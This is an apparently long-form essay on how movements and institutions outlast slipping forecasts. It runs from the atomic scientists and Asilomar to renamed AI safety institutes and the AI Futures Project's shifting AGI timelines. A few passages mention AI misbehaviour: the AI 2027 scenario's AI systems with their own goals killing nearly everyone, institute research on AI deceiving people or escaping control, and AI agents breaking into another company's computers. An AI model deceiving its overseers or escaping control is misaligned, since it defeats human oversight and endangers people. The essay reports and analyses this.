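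Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that the drift was common but not inevitable. Garner (formerly Ash) and Zald recall in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* (2012) that the article grew out of a seminar three years earlier, where the class discussed organizations that had vanished, merged, split, or become more radical or more democratic. Zald and Ash expected Michels's pattern mainly in movements they called becalmed, which have found a secure niche but have stopped growing and no longer expect to reach their goal soon. A group that has just moved its forecast back by fifteen years could easily become becalmed. Members who joined to prevent an imminent disaster would gradually leave, and people who stay for the salary or companionship would gain influence.

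In a 1988 study, the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg compared 13 American abortion-rights organizations. Those with written procedures and a settled division of labor lasted longer because they did not depend on particular people. Volunteers were more likely to start new groups and invent tactics, while professional staff preferred methods that suit regular office work, such as lobbying and lawsuits. NARAL became more professional and formal after *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* cites Staggenborg's finding that this helped it survive. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) describes the same tradeoff between tactical innovation and survival.

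Formal procedures may be partly a result of a group's stability rather than its cause. A group with a reliable income can afford an accountant, and it would probably have lasted longer than a poor group anyway. Among the peace groups surveyed in 1988, small, moderately professionalized groups closed more often than all-volunteer ones. Kleidman found that researchers disagreed about whether paid staff weaken volunteering, which was only one of three patterns in the studies he reviewed. Staff probably help most once a group can pay them without a new emergency every year.

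### Surviving as something else

An organization can also survive by abandoning its original purpose, which is called goal displacement. One example is the Montana sect that ended up running its council by *Robert's Rules of Order*. Official bodies also risk capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribes, because the people who understand a new technology mostly work for the companies that make it, and an agency that offends those companies may lose its source of data and future recruits.

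A change of goal can be sensible, though. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later called the March of Dimes, had raised money to fight polio. After a vaccine became available in 1955, the foundation kept its network of volunteers and turned to birth defects. Capture is also a matter of degree, and an agency that refused all contact with companies would know too little to regulate them. Publishing results and appointing outsiders can reduce the risk. One way to judge whether an institution still serves its original cause is to look for actions that the first campaigners would have wanted and that lost it money, access or allies.

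### The atomic scientists

In September 1945, scientists at the Chicago laboratory that had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Atomic Scientists of Chicago. They began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, according to AIP's *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records*. Similar groups from other laboratories joined them in what became the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation gives its two early goals, neither of which had a date attached, as educating the public and securing a law to ensure civilian control of atomic energy.

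Atomic scientists warned the public that another war would be fatal to civilization and that only international control of atomic energy could prevent it. Drueding (2004) reports in *The Natural Business of a Scientist* that they sold and gave away about 100,000 copies of their 1946 book, *One World or None*. The chemist Harold Urey thought the Soviet Union would have a stockpile of bombs within eight years and that war would then be inevitable, according to TIME's *Atomic Age* (1947). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and had a stockpile well before the eight years were up. The world stayed divided and built thousands of warheads, but so far it has had neither world government nor nuclear war, the two outcomes in the book's title.

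But the scientists' movement declined before any of its dates could pass. By September 1946 the federation owed $10,000, more than two-fifths of what it had spent from January to August. A sister group, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, chaired by Albert Einstein, had raised nearly $100,000 with its first appeal. That November it announced a campaign to raise $1,000,000, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). But the committee could not rescue the federation, because it would have lost its tax exemption by paying for lobbying. The federation therefore set up a separate educational body, which could take the committee's money but had to present both sides of any question. Tax law may explain part of Staggenborg's finding, since it can push an organization toward safer tactics whatever its staff prefer.

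The Emergency Committee stopped raising money in 1948 although it still had at least 15,000 financial supporters. Its fundraiser, Harold Oram, explained in a memo that the members no longer agreed on what to ask for. Some scientists wanted a world government, others wanted patience with the United Nations, and Urey was considering an alliance against totalitarian states. Only eight of the committee's twelve members had signed its latest statement.

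Anti-communism further damaged the movement. In 1946 its leaders dismissed Daniel Melcher, who ran its public information office, over suspicions about his loyalty, and 13 of his 14 staff resigned. Scientists who spoke out risked losing their security clearances and therefore their jobs. They also had less reason to campaign, because Congress had put atomic energy under civilian control in August 1946, as the movement had wanted, and the government was hiring scientists as advisers.

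The Federation of American Scientists had nearly 2,500 members in 1948, according to its *Our History*. Briggle's encyclopedia article *Federation of American Scientists* reports that it shrank from about thirty chapters in the 1950s to two by 1970, and that its budget in 1969 was roughly $7,000. The federation appointed Jeremy Stone as president in 1970, and he was its only employee for five years. Membership grew by 450% between 1970 and 1974.

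By 2004 the federation had a budget of $3 million, about 80 times its 1969 budget after inflation, but only a little over 2,000 members. Their dues brought in $125,000, or 4% of the budget. Foundations supplied about two-thirds of the money and government grants the rest. The federation had survived by changing from a mass organization of volunteer physicists into one staffed by professional analysts.

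It is less clear whether this was goal displacement. The federation still worked on nuclear weapons. It also published a newsletter on government secrecy while taking government grants, which is some evidence against capture. Steven Aftergood, who followed government security issues for the federation, said in Inside Science's *When Physics Faced the Darkest Part of Reality* that he saw "a continuity" with the founders, though one would expect an employee to think so.

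### Why a magazine and a meeting lasted

The Emergency Committee used its last appeal to finance the *Bulletin* and told its supporters to back the magazine from then on. The *Bulletin* may have outlasted the committee because a magazine can print both sides of a dispute and keep readers on each side, while a lobby needs its members to agree on a demand. Its Doomsday Clock also kept it in the news without committing it to a date for catastrophe.

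The Pugwash conferences began with a manifesto that Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued in 1955. Two years later, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They came by invitation and spoke as private individuals, so they could discuss proposals that their governments were not ready to make. Like the small groups that keep a movement going in abeyance, Pugwash had no mass membership to lose when the public stopped worrying. It shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

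Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) draws on research into when experts persuade governments. Experts do best when the issue is urgent but uncertain, they can reach decision-makers, good data exist, they get involved before positions harden, and they agree among themselves more than their rivals do. Belfield cites the role of nuclear scientists and strategists in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. The atomic scientists of 1945 met most of these conditions when they campaigned for civilian control, but by 1948 they no longer agreed among themselves and the two superpowers had fixed positions.

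### The bombs that were certain to go off

In December 1960, the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that it was a certainty that "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." Mueller (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, includes this in a long list of failed nuclear warnings, along with John F. Kennedy's 1960 prediction that ten, 15 or 20 countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1964 election. By the end of 1964, five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

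Mueller leaves out that Snow's forecast was conditional on the great powers failing to agree on a ban on nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all tests except those underground, so Snow's defenders can say that the condition was not met. This defense is only partial, because both superpowers kept building warheads after the treaty and China tested its first bomb in 1964, much as Snow had feared. Snow also had no good grounds for certainty. Unlike extinction, the event he forecast could have left survivors to observe it, so its failure to occur counts against him as it would with any ordinary forecast.

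Snow's ten-year deadline passed in December 1970 without visible harm to the institutions. He had spoken for himself, and neither the *Bulletin* nor Pugwash had staked its work on his prediction. Their editors and organizers could still point to the Cuban missile crisis, which was much better evidence of danger than his speech. Membership of the Federation of American Scientists was starting to recover at the time, more because of Stone and the ongoing disputes over missile defense than because of anyone's view of Snow.

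These bodies' survival doesn't show that their warnings were sound. Mueller thinks that either "we are the luckiest people in history" or people have overstated the risks, and he blames exaggerated fear of nuclear weapons for trillions of dollars in spending and for the Iraq war. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald replied in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* that enough near misses had occurred to show the danger. Mueller grants that awareness of the danger led to better safety practices, which would have made a disaster less likely. *Nuclear Protest Movements* adds that campaigners helped to stigmatize the bomb even as their groups shrank.

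The *Bulletin* at least had an editor, John Mecklin, whose job was to answer criticism. A week after the article appeared online, he published a reply calling Mueller "dead wrong". The Y2K bodies had closed too soon to defend their work in this way.

### Genetic engineering and rules that could loosen

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumors in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxins or the genes of tumor viruses.

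The letter's signers said they did not know how dangerous the work was and asked for time to find out. They did not predict an epidemic by any date. They also bore much of the burden of the delay, since some had planned such experiments themselves. As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the moratorium until February 1975, when about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. The attendees agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk.

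The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that funds most such research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed cabinets behind airlocks. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The agency banned a few kinds of experiment. It could lower the containment level for an experiment when evidence showed less danger than biologists had feared.

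Quiet years under strict rules could not have provided much evidence that the technology was safe without them, because the rules themselves might have prevented accidents. Quiet years under loose rules would have been more informative, but loosening the rules just to find out would have been reckless. Researchers therefore needed tests that did not put the public at risk.

Government scientists at a high-containment laboratory exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. Critics objected that some forms of the DNA did infect mice when injected. Other specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not plausibly cause an epidemic. NIH relaxed its guidelines for recombinant DNA research in stages from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.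 Laboratories around the world went on to do this research on a large scale, and the feared epidemic did not occur.

The people who raised the alarm had asked for a temporary precaution and accepted in advance that evidence could end it, so scientists could conclude that the original fear had been largely mistaken without disowning them. James Watson, a discoverer of DNA's structure who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted the whole episode and often said so. But Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980, and people still cite Asilomar as a model of responsible science.

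Critics objected that the scientists had chosen who would decide. Senator Edward Kennedy said in 1975 that they were making public policy in private. The activist group Science for the People pointed out that technicians and cleaners, who would be exposed first, had no say. The organizers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. NIH had a conflict of interest because it was both the main funder of the research and its regulator, and its guidelines did not bind private companies. Some historians think that commercial pressure and scientists' lobbying did as much as the experiments to loosen the rules. Congress dropped a series of bills that would have imposed stricter controls.

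Defenders reply that a narrow agenda made agreement possible in four days. There is also some evidence that ordinary citizens would have decided much the same. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of residents with no stake in the research. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. The complaint about exclusion still holds, because people can object to having no say even in a decision they would have supported.

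NIH's advisory committee continued after the fear that led to its creation had faded. The government added more members from outside the field in 1978, and the committee later spent decades reviewing experiments in human gene therapy. In 2019 NIH renamed it and widened its remit to cover emerging biotechnologies. This looks much like the move from polio to birth defects, and it kept people with relevant experience available for the next dispute.

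### Two AI institutes change their names

AI researchers began seeking official bodies for AI well before their warnings were widely reported. Belfield lists the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, announced in 2017, as something the AI community had proposed and argued for. It became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024. Britain and the United States also announced institutes to study the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025.

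| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| New name | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) |
| Work that continued | Testing advanced models for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities; research on loss of human control | Testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks, under voluntary agreements with companies |
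| Work dropped or played down | Bias and freedom of speech | Safety as the stated purpose |
| Work added or given more weight | Criminal misuse, such as fraud and child abuse images | Assessing foreign models; resisting foreign rules that the government considers burdensome |
| Funding | About £66 million a year, as of 2025 | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 |

Renaming the British institute mostly preserved its work. The institute kept its technical teams and continued to study whether AI systems might deceive people or escape their control. In July 2025 it and several partners launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Researchers who cared about bias lost the most, but bias had never been the main concern of people worried about catastrophe.

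The American change was larger. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept testing models, and OpenAI and Anthropic said in September 2025 that they were still working with it. That month the center also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering security flaws and how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives. Campaigners in 2023 would have recognized the security tests, but probably not the interest in national rivalry.

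The center's remit also refers to "demonstrable" risks. Tests can show that a model helps a novice make a toxin, but nobody can demonstrate a loss of control over a far more capable system that does not yet exist. The change therefore kept much of the testing but replaced part of its purpose, and the people worried about the most distant risks lost the most. They may still have done better than under the old name, since an administration hostile to talk of "AI safety" might have closed the institute.

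Capture by AI companies is a serious concern for both institutes. Companies give them early access to models voluntarily, and neither institute began with the power to stop a release. An institute that published an embarrassing result could find it harder to get access to the next model. Companies still have a reason to cooperate, because governments know things about weapons and foreign hackers that they can't easily share with outsiders. Legislators could require access, perhaps for any model above a measurable threshold, so that the institutes wouldn't depend on the companies' goodwill.

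Neither government gave a slipped forecast as its reason for the change, and neither institute had a date in its remit. Elections explain the timing better. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and Donald Trump had returned to the White House in January 2025. An official body has to suit whoever wins the next election, even though it doesn't have to persuade donors that disaster is near. Ministers and officials had created both institutes without legislation, so their successors could rename them without it.

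## How AI forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026

Some of the people who had warned about AI had a date to defend, though neither AI institute did. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, has kept an unusually detailed public record of its changing forecasts. It became widely known in April 2025 for a scenario with 2027 in its title. Over the next nine months its forecasters moved their dates later, and newspapers reported that they had postponed doomsday. In 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier again, and by November they thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027 after all.

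### A story set in the most likely year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company whose AI systems learn to do all of its programming early in 2027. The systems then take over the company's research, each version designs a better one, and by the end of the year they far surpass people at every intellectual task. In one ending, the company keeps racing its Chinese rivals, and AI systems with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps control. The scenario's stated goal was "predictive accuracy", and it included many numbers that readers could check later, such as test scores and company revenues.

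The year in the title of *AI 2027* was roughly the one its authors thought most likely, but their median forecasts were later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that when the team began drafting in early 2024, 2027 was the median of the lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. His median had moved later by the time they published. The team kept the 2027 setting because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work, and they still thought 2027 was about as likely as any other single year.

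The group publishes dates for several milestones, which are easy to confuse.

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| AGI (the group's "Top-Expert-Dominating AI") | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks |
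| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of those tasks |

In April 2025 the group used the "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding version of the first milestone. A forecaster who expects an automated coder in 2029 may not expect AGI until a year or more later, so forecasters can seem to have changed their minds when they have only switched milestones.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians for AGI alone.

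| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Their previous changes were much larger and nearly all toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 when the scenario came out.

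### Why the dates moved later

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed people who had expected a leap. That month Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 after talking to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Greenblatt had just written in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that AGI before 2029 now seemed much less likely. But in a comment published by Redwood Research (2025), he said most of his update came from other things he had learned that year, which the release had prompted him to write up.

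Greenblatt relied partly on a measure called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run, so progress was around 50% faster than its historical rate. Greenblatt still moved his forecast later, because he had seen good arguments for an even bigger jump in 2025, which did not happen. Someone who heard only that the date had slipped might have concluded that AI progress was slowing down.

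Corrections to the AI Futures Project's own model probably mattered more than new evidence. Lifland moved his median to 2033 in July 2025 because of these corrections and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In December the group replaced the model. At median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicted 2032. According to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the later date came mostly from better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, and the improvements to the model changed the group's views more than new evidence did.

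That is a less flattering reason to change a forecast than unexpected events, because the mistake was already there when the group published. Lifland suspected that the old model had faults he couldn't see, so he partly protected himself by giving 2030 as his own median for a superhuman coder, later than the model's December 2028.

### How a later median became a postponed doomsday

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The story, which also appeared in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that he and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". It did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, and it quoted Kokotajlo saying that their timelines had been longer than 2027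 from the start.

The AI Futures Project replied that this story and similar ones in the Independent, the Washington Post and other outlets contained substantial errors. Several had compared the old mode with a new median, or with the new model's output at median settings. That comparison counts the gap between mode and median as part of the change in forecast. Reporters had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although they came from Lifland's settings. Some stories implied that the group had once been confident about 2027.

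The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but they greatly exaggerated how far. A fair comparison uses the same person, milestone and statistic. Lifland's median for full automation of coding moved about two years, from 2030 to early 2032, although the definition also became slightly easier to meet. The newspapers' phrase "early 2030s, as opposed to 2027" suggests a shift closer to five years. Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder in January was late 2029, not the early 2030s.

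The title is partly to blame. The group stressed its uncertainty several times in the scenario, but it concedes that it did not report its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It did not add a note to the website saying that 2027 was the modal year until November 22, 2025, more than seven months after publication. Lifland says the team chose a concrete story partly because it would reach a wide audience and feel more real than an abstract argument. Putting a year in the title serves the same purpose, so the group can't be very surprised that people remember the year better than the distribution around it.

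Choosing the most likely year is still defensible, because a detailed story has to happen in some year. A title with a median year, 2028 for Kokotajlo or 2031 for Lifland, would have caused the same confusion when the forecasts moved. Leaving the authors' medians off the first page was a more avoidable mistake, since one line there would have made the January comparison much harder to get wrong. The group used a year in a title again in 2026, when it published *AI 2040: Plan A*.

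### Grading the scenario against 2025

A scenario that makes numerical predictions can be partly tested before its main event. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. At that pace, each year of the scenario would take about a year and a half, and the events it set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

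Some of the scenario's predictions were much closer than others. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

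The 65% figure warrants some caution because the group graded its own predictions and the result depends on how they are averaged. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the group considered this method worse. The graph of time horizons that the group originally published also contained an error. Actual progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical curve from the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve on the graph. The lower figure is the right one for judging what the group told the public.

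More seriously, AI's speedup of AI research was well behind schedule, largely because the estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario had been lowered. The scenario's explosion in AI progress depends on that speedup, so averaging it with revenue and computing power made the scenario look closer to reality than it was on the most important point.

Later data fit the scenario better. By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had revised the 65% to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put the figure between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. The project thought the scenario's account of early 2026 was very accurate but called the mid-2026 part more of a miss. In the scenario, for instance, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, which apparently had not happened.

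### Earlier again in April and August

The forecasts had begun to move back by then. These forecasts are the two men's medians for an automated coder, so they aren't comparable with the AGI dates in the earlier table.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
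| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding than expected. METR had improved its measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought an automated coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he now thought one-year tasks would be sufficient. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so on a steady trend that judgment alone would bring the date forward by about six months. The AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier.

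In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of estimating the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up their programmers. A simple version of the second starts from Kokotajlo's guesses that AI made coding twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20 times. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model also allows AI to speed up the research that produces better AI, and Kokotajlo's final median was six months earlier.

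All three methods gave him similar dates, which he found somewhat reassuring. The forecasters admit that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views when they chose the inputs. They were also still very uncertain, and Lifland's central 80% interval for the arrival of an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

In August they also changed what they were forecasting, assuming from then on that AI development would go as fast as was technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, though some of the forecasters had already assumed it. The change made the forecasts conditional, so if governments or companies slow AI down, its late arrival will not prove the forecasts wrong.

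### Most other forecasters had been too slow

In October, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders expected slightly faster progress. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18.

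Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI passed that in 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

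Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, although he relies on the group's own estimate of 70% to 90% for its overall pace. His revenue example doesn't depend on that estimate. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Test scores and revenue are easy to check within 18 months, but they don't test the scenario's main claim, its dates for AGI, which are still in the future. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far.

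### The METR report and the return to 2027

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AGI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The forecaster who gave 65% now expected AGI sooner than Kokotajlo had when the scenario came out.

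Their biggest reason was a report that METR had published five days earlier. METR's researchers had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, making as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI itself.

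Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold research speedup due to AI. The speedup had been far behind the scenario in February, but now seemed to be about five months ahead.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would take a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. A model's abilities depend on both the computing power used to train it and the quality of the training methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten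 because easy improvements run out. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times, though people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

The evidence has serious limits. It measures only growth in an internal index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with METR's 95% confidence interval running from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's finding also covers only well-specified, computer-gradable tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look faster.

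Outsiders can't check much of the evidence on whether AI R&D at Anthropic is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about parts of the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released.

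Even at its most aggressive settings, Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup as large as 1.7 by November. When uncertain evidence contradicts a model that strongly, there is reason to doubt both. The team mostly looked for faults in the model and reached no firm conclusion. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

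Others took the report seriously but did not fully accept the group's forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, but thought many should have moved their dates months earlier, since the companies had been saying much the same thing.

### A slip before the date

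As of early December 2026, the year in the scenario's title had not begun, so nobody had seen its main prediction fail. Forecasters moved the date later in 2025, then reversed most of that change in 2026. Revising a forecast before its date arrives is a milder kind of slip than missing the date.

Forecasters acting in good faith can move their dates in both directions. If they could tell that their next change would be toward a later date, they should have made it already, so honest revisions should be hard to predict. But these swings were large. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved about two years earlier between January and August 2026, and much of the group's 2025 delay had come from its own modeling. So a policy that made sense only if one of these medians was right to within a year would have been a poor bet throughout.

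The November forecast also puts the group's credibility at greater risk than the title did. In April 2025 both men thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027, so a 2027 without AGI would not have embarrassed them much. All of the November authors now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely that year. If 2027 ends without one and nobody has deliberately slowed development, they will have missed a joint public forecast that they made with little time left to revise it.

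## How AI safety groups fared while the forecasts moved

From August 2025 until about April 2026, AI safety groups campaigned while their best-known forecasters were moving their dates later and White House officials were saying the warnings had been wrong. There is little sign that the groups lost money or supporters in those months. But they never had to get through a long delay, because AI progress sped up, AI agents broke into another company's computers, and American voters turned against data centers.

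### What the coalition is made of

Research nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR test AI systems and study how to control them. Policy groups such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute propose laws and organize open letters. PauseAI and Stop AI hold protests. Newer groups spend money on elections. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), pays for much of the research.

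In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) sorts the people fighting over American AI policy into six camps. The AI Safety camp thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for the leading companies. Its main election network, Public First, received $40 million from Anthropic, an odd ally because it builds the kind of AI the camp wants to regulate. Another camp, the AI Populists, includes teachers' unions and tech workers who think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself.

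Safety groups and populists both want limits on AI companies, but it is unclear how much they coordinate. If they coordinate little, the populists are allies of the coalition rather than members.

| Part of the coalition | Examples | Does its case need a near date? |
|---|---|---|
| Research nonprofits | Redwood Research, METR, FAR.AI | Mostly no. The AI Futures Project, which publishes dates, is an exception |
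| Policy groups | Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute | Not for testing and reporting rules, but a near date makes an immediate halt easier to defend |
| Protest groups | PauseAI, Stop AI | Not for their demands, but Stop AI's case for breaking the law leans on one |
| Election groups | Public First | No, though it asks for rules now |
| Funders | Coefficient Giving | Partly, since one of its teams plans for powerful AI within a few years |
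| Allies | Unions, churches, opponents of data centers, children's advocates | No |

Most of these groups could keep asking for the same things if the forecast slipped by fifteen years, but some of their spokespeople had cited near dates. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2025 that the world was two years away from something it could lose control over. A group like his could drop the date without changing its program, though journalists could still quote what he said.

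### "Doomer narratives were wrong"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The model set records on some tests, but bugs spoiled the launch, and OpenAI angered users by cutting off its older models without warning. Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

In his post, quoted more fully in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks wrote that the doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI model would improve itself and leave every rival behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar test scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specializing in different skills. He did not deny that AI was improving, and he allowed that the situation could change.

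This is a reasonable argument against anyone who had expected a take-off by the middle of 2025. But in *AI 2027*, AI does not take over AI research until 2027, so someone who believed that scenario would also have expected no runaway leader in August 2025. The close competition that Sacks described was therefore very weak evidence against it. His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". One disappointing product could not prove that, especially since the dates in most of the forecasts had not yet arrived.

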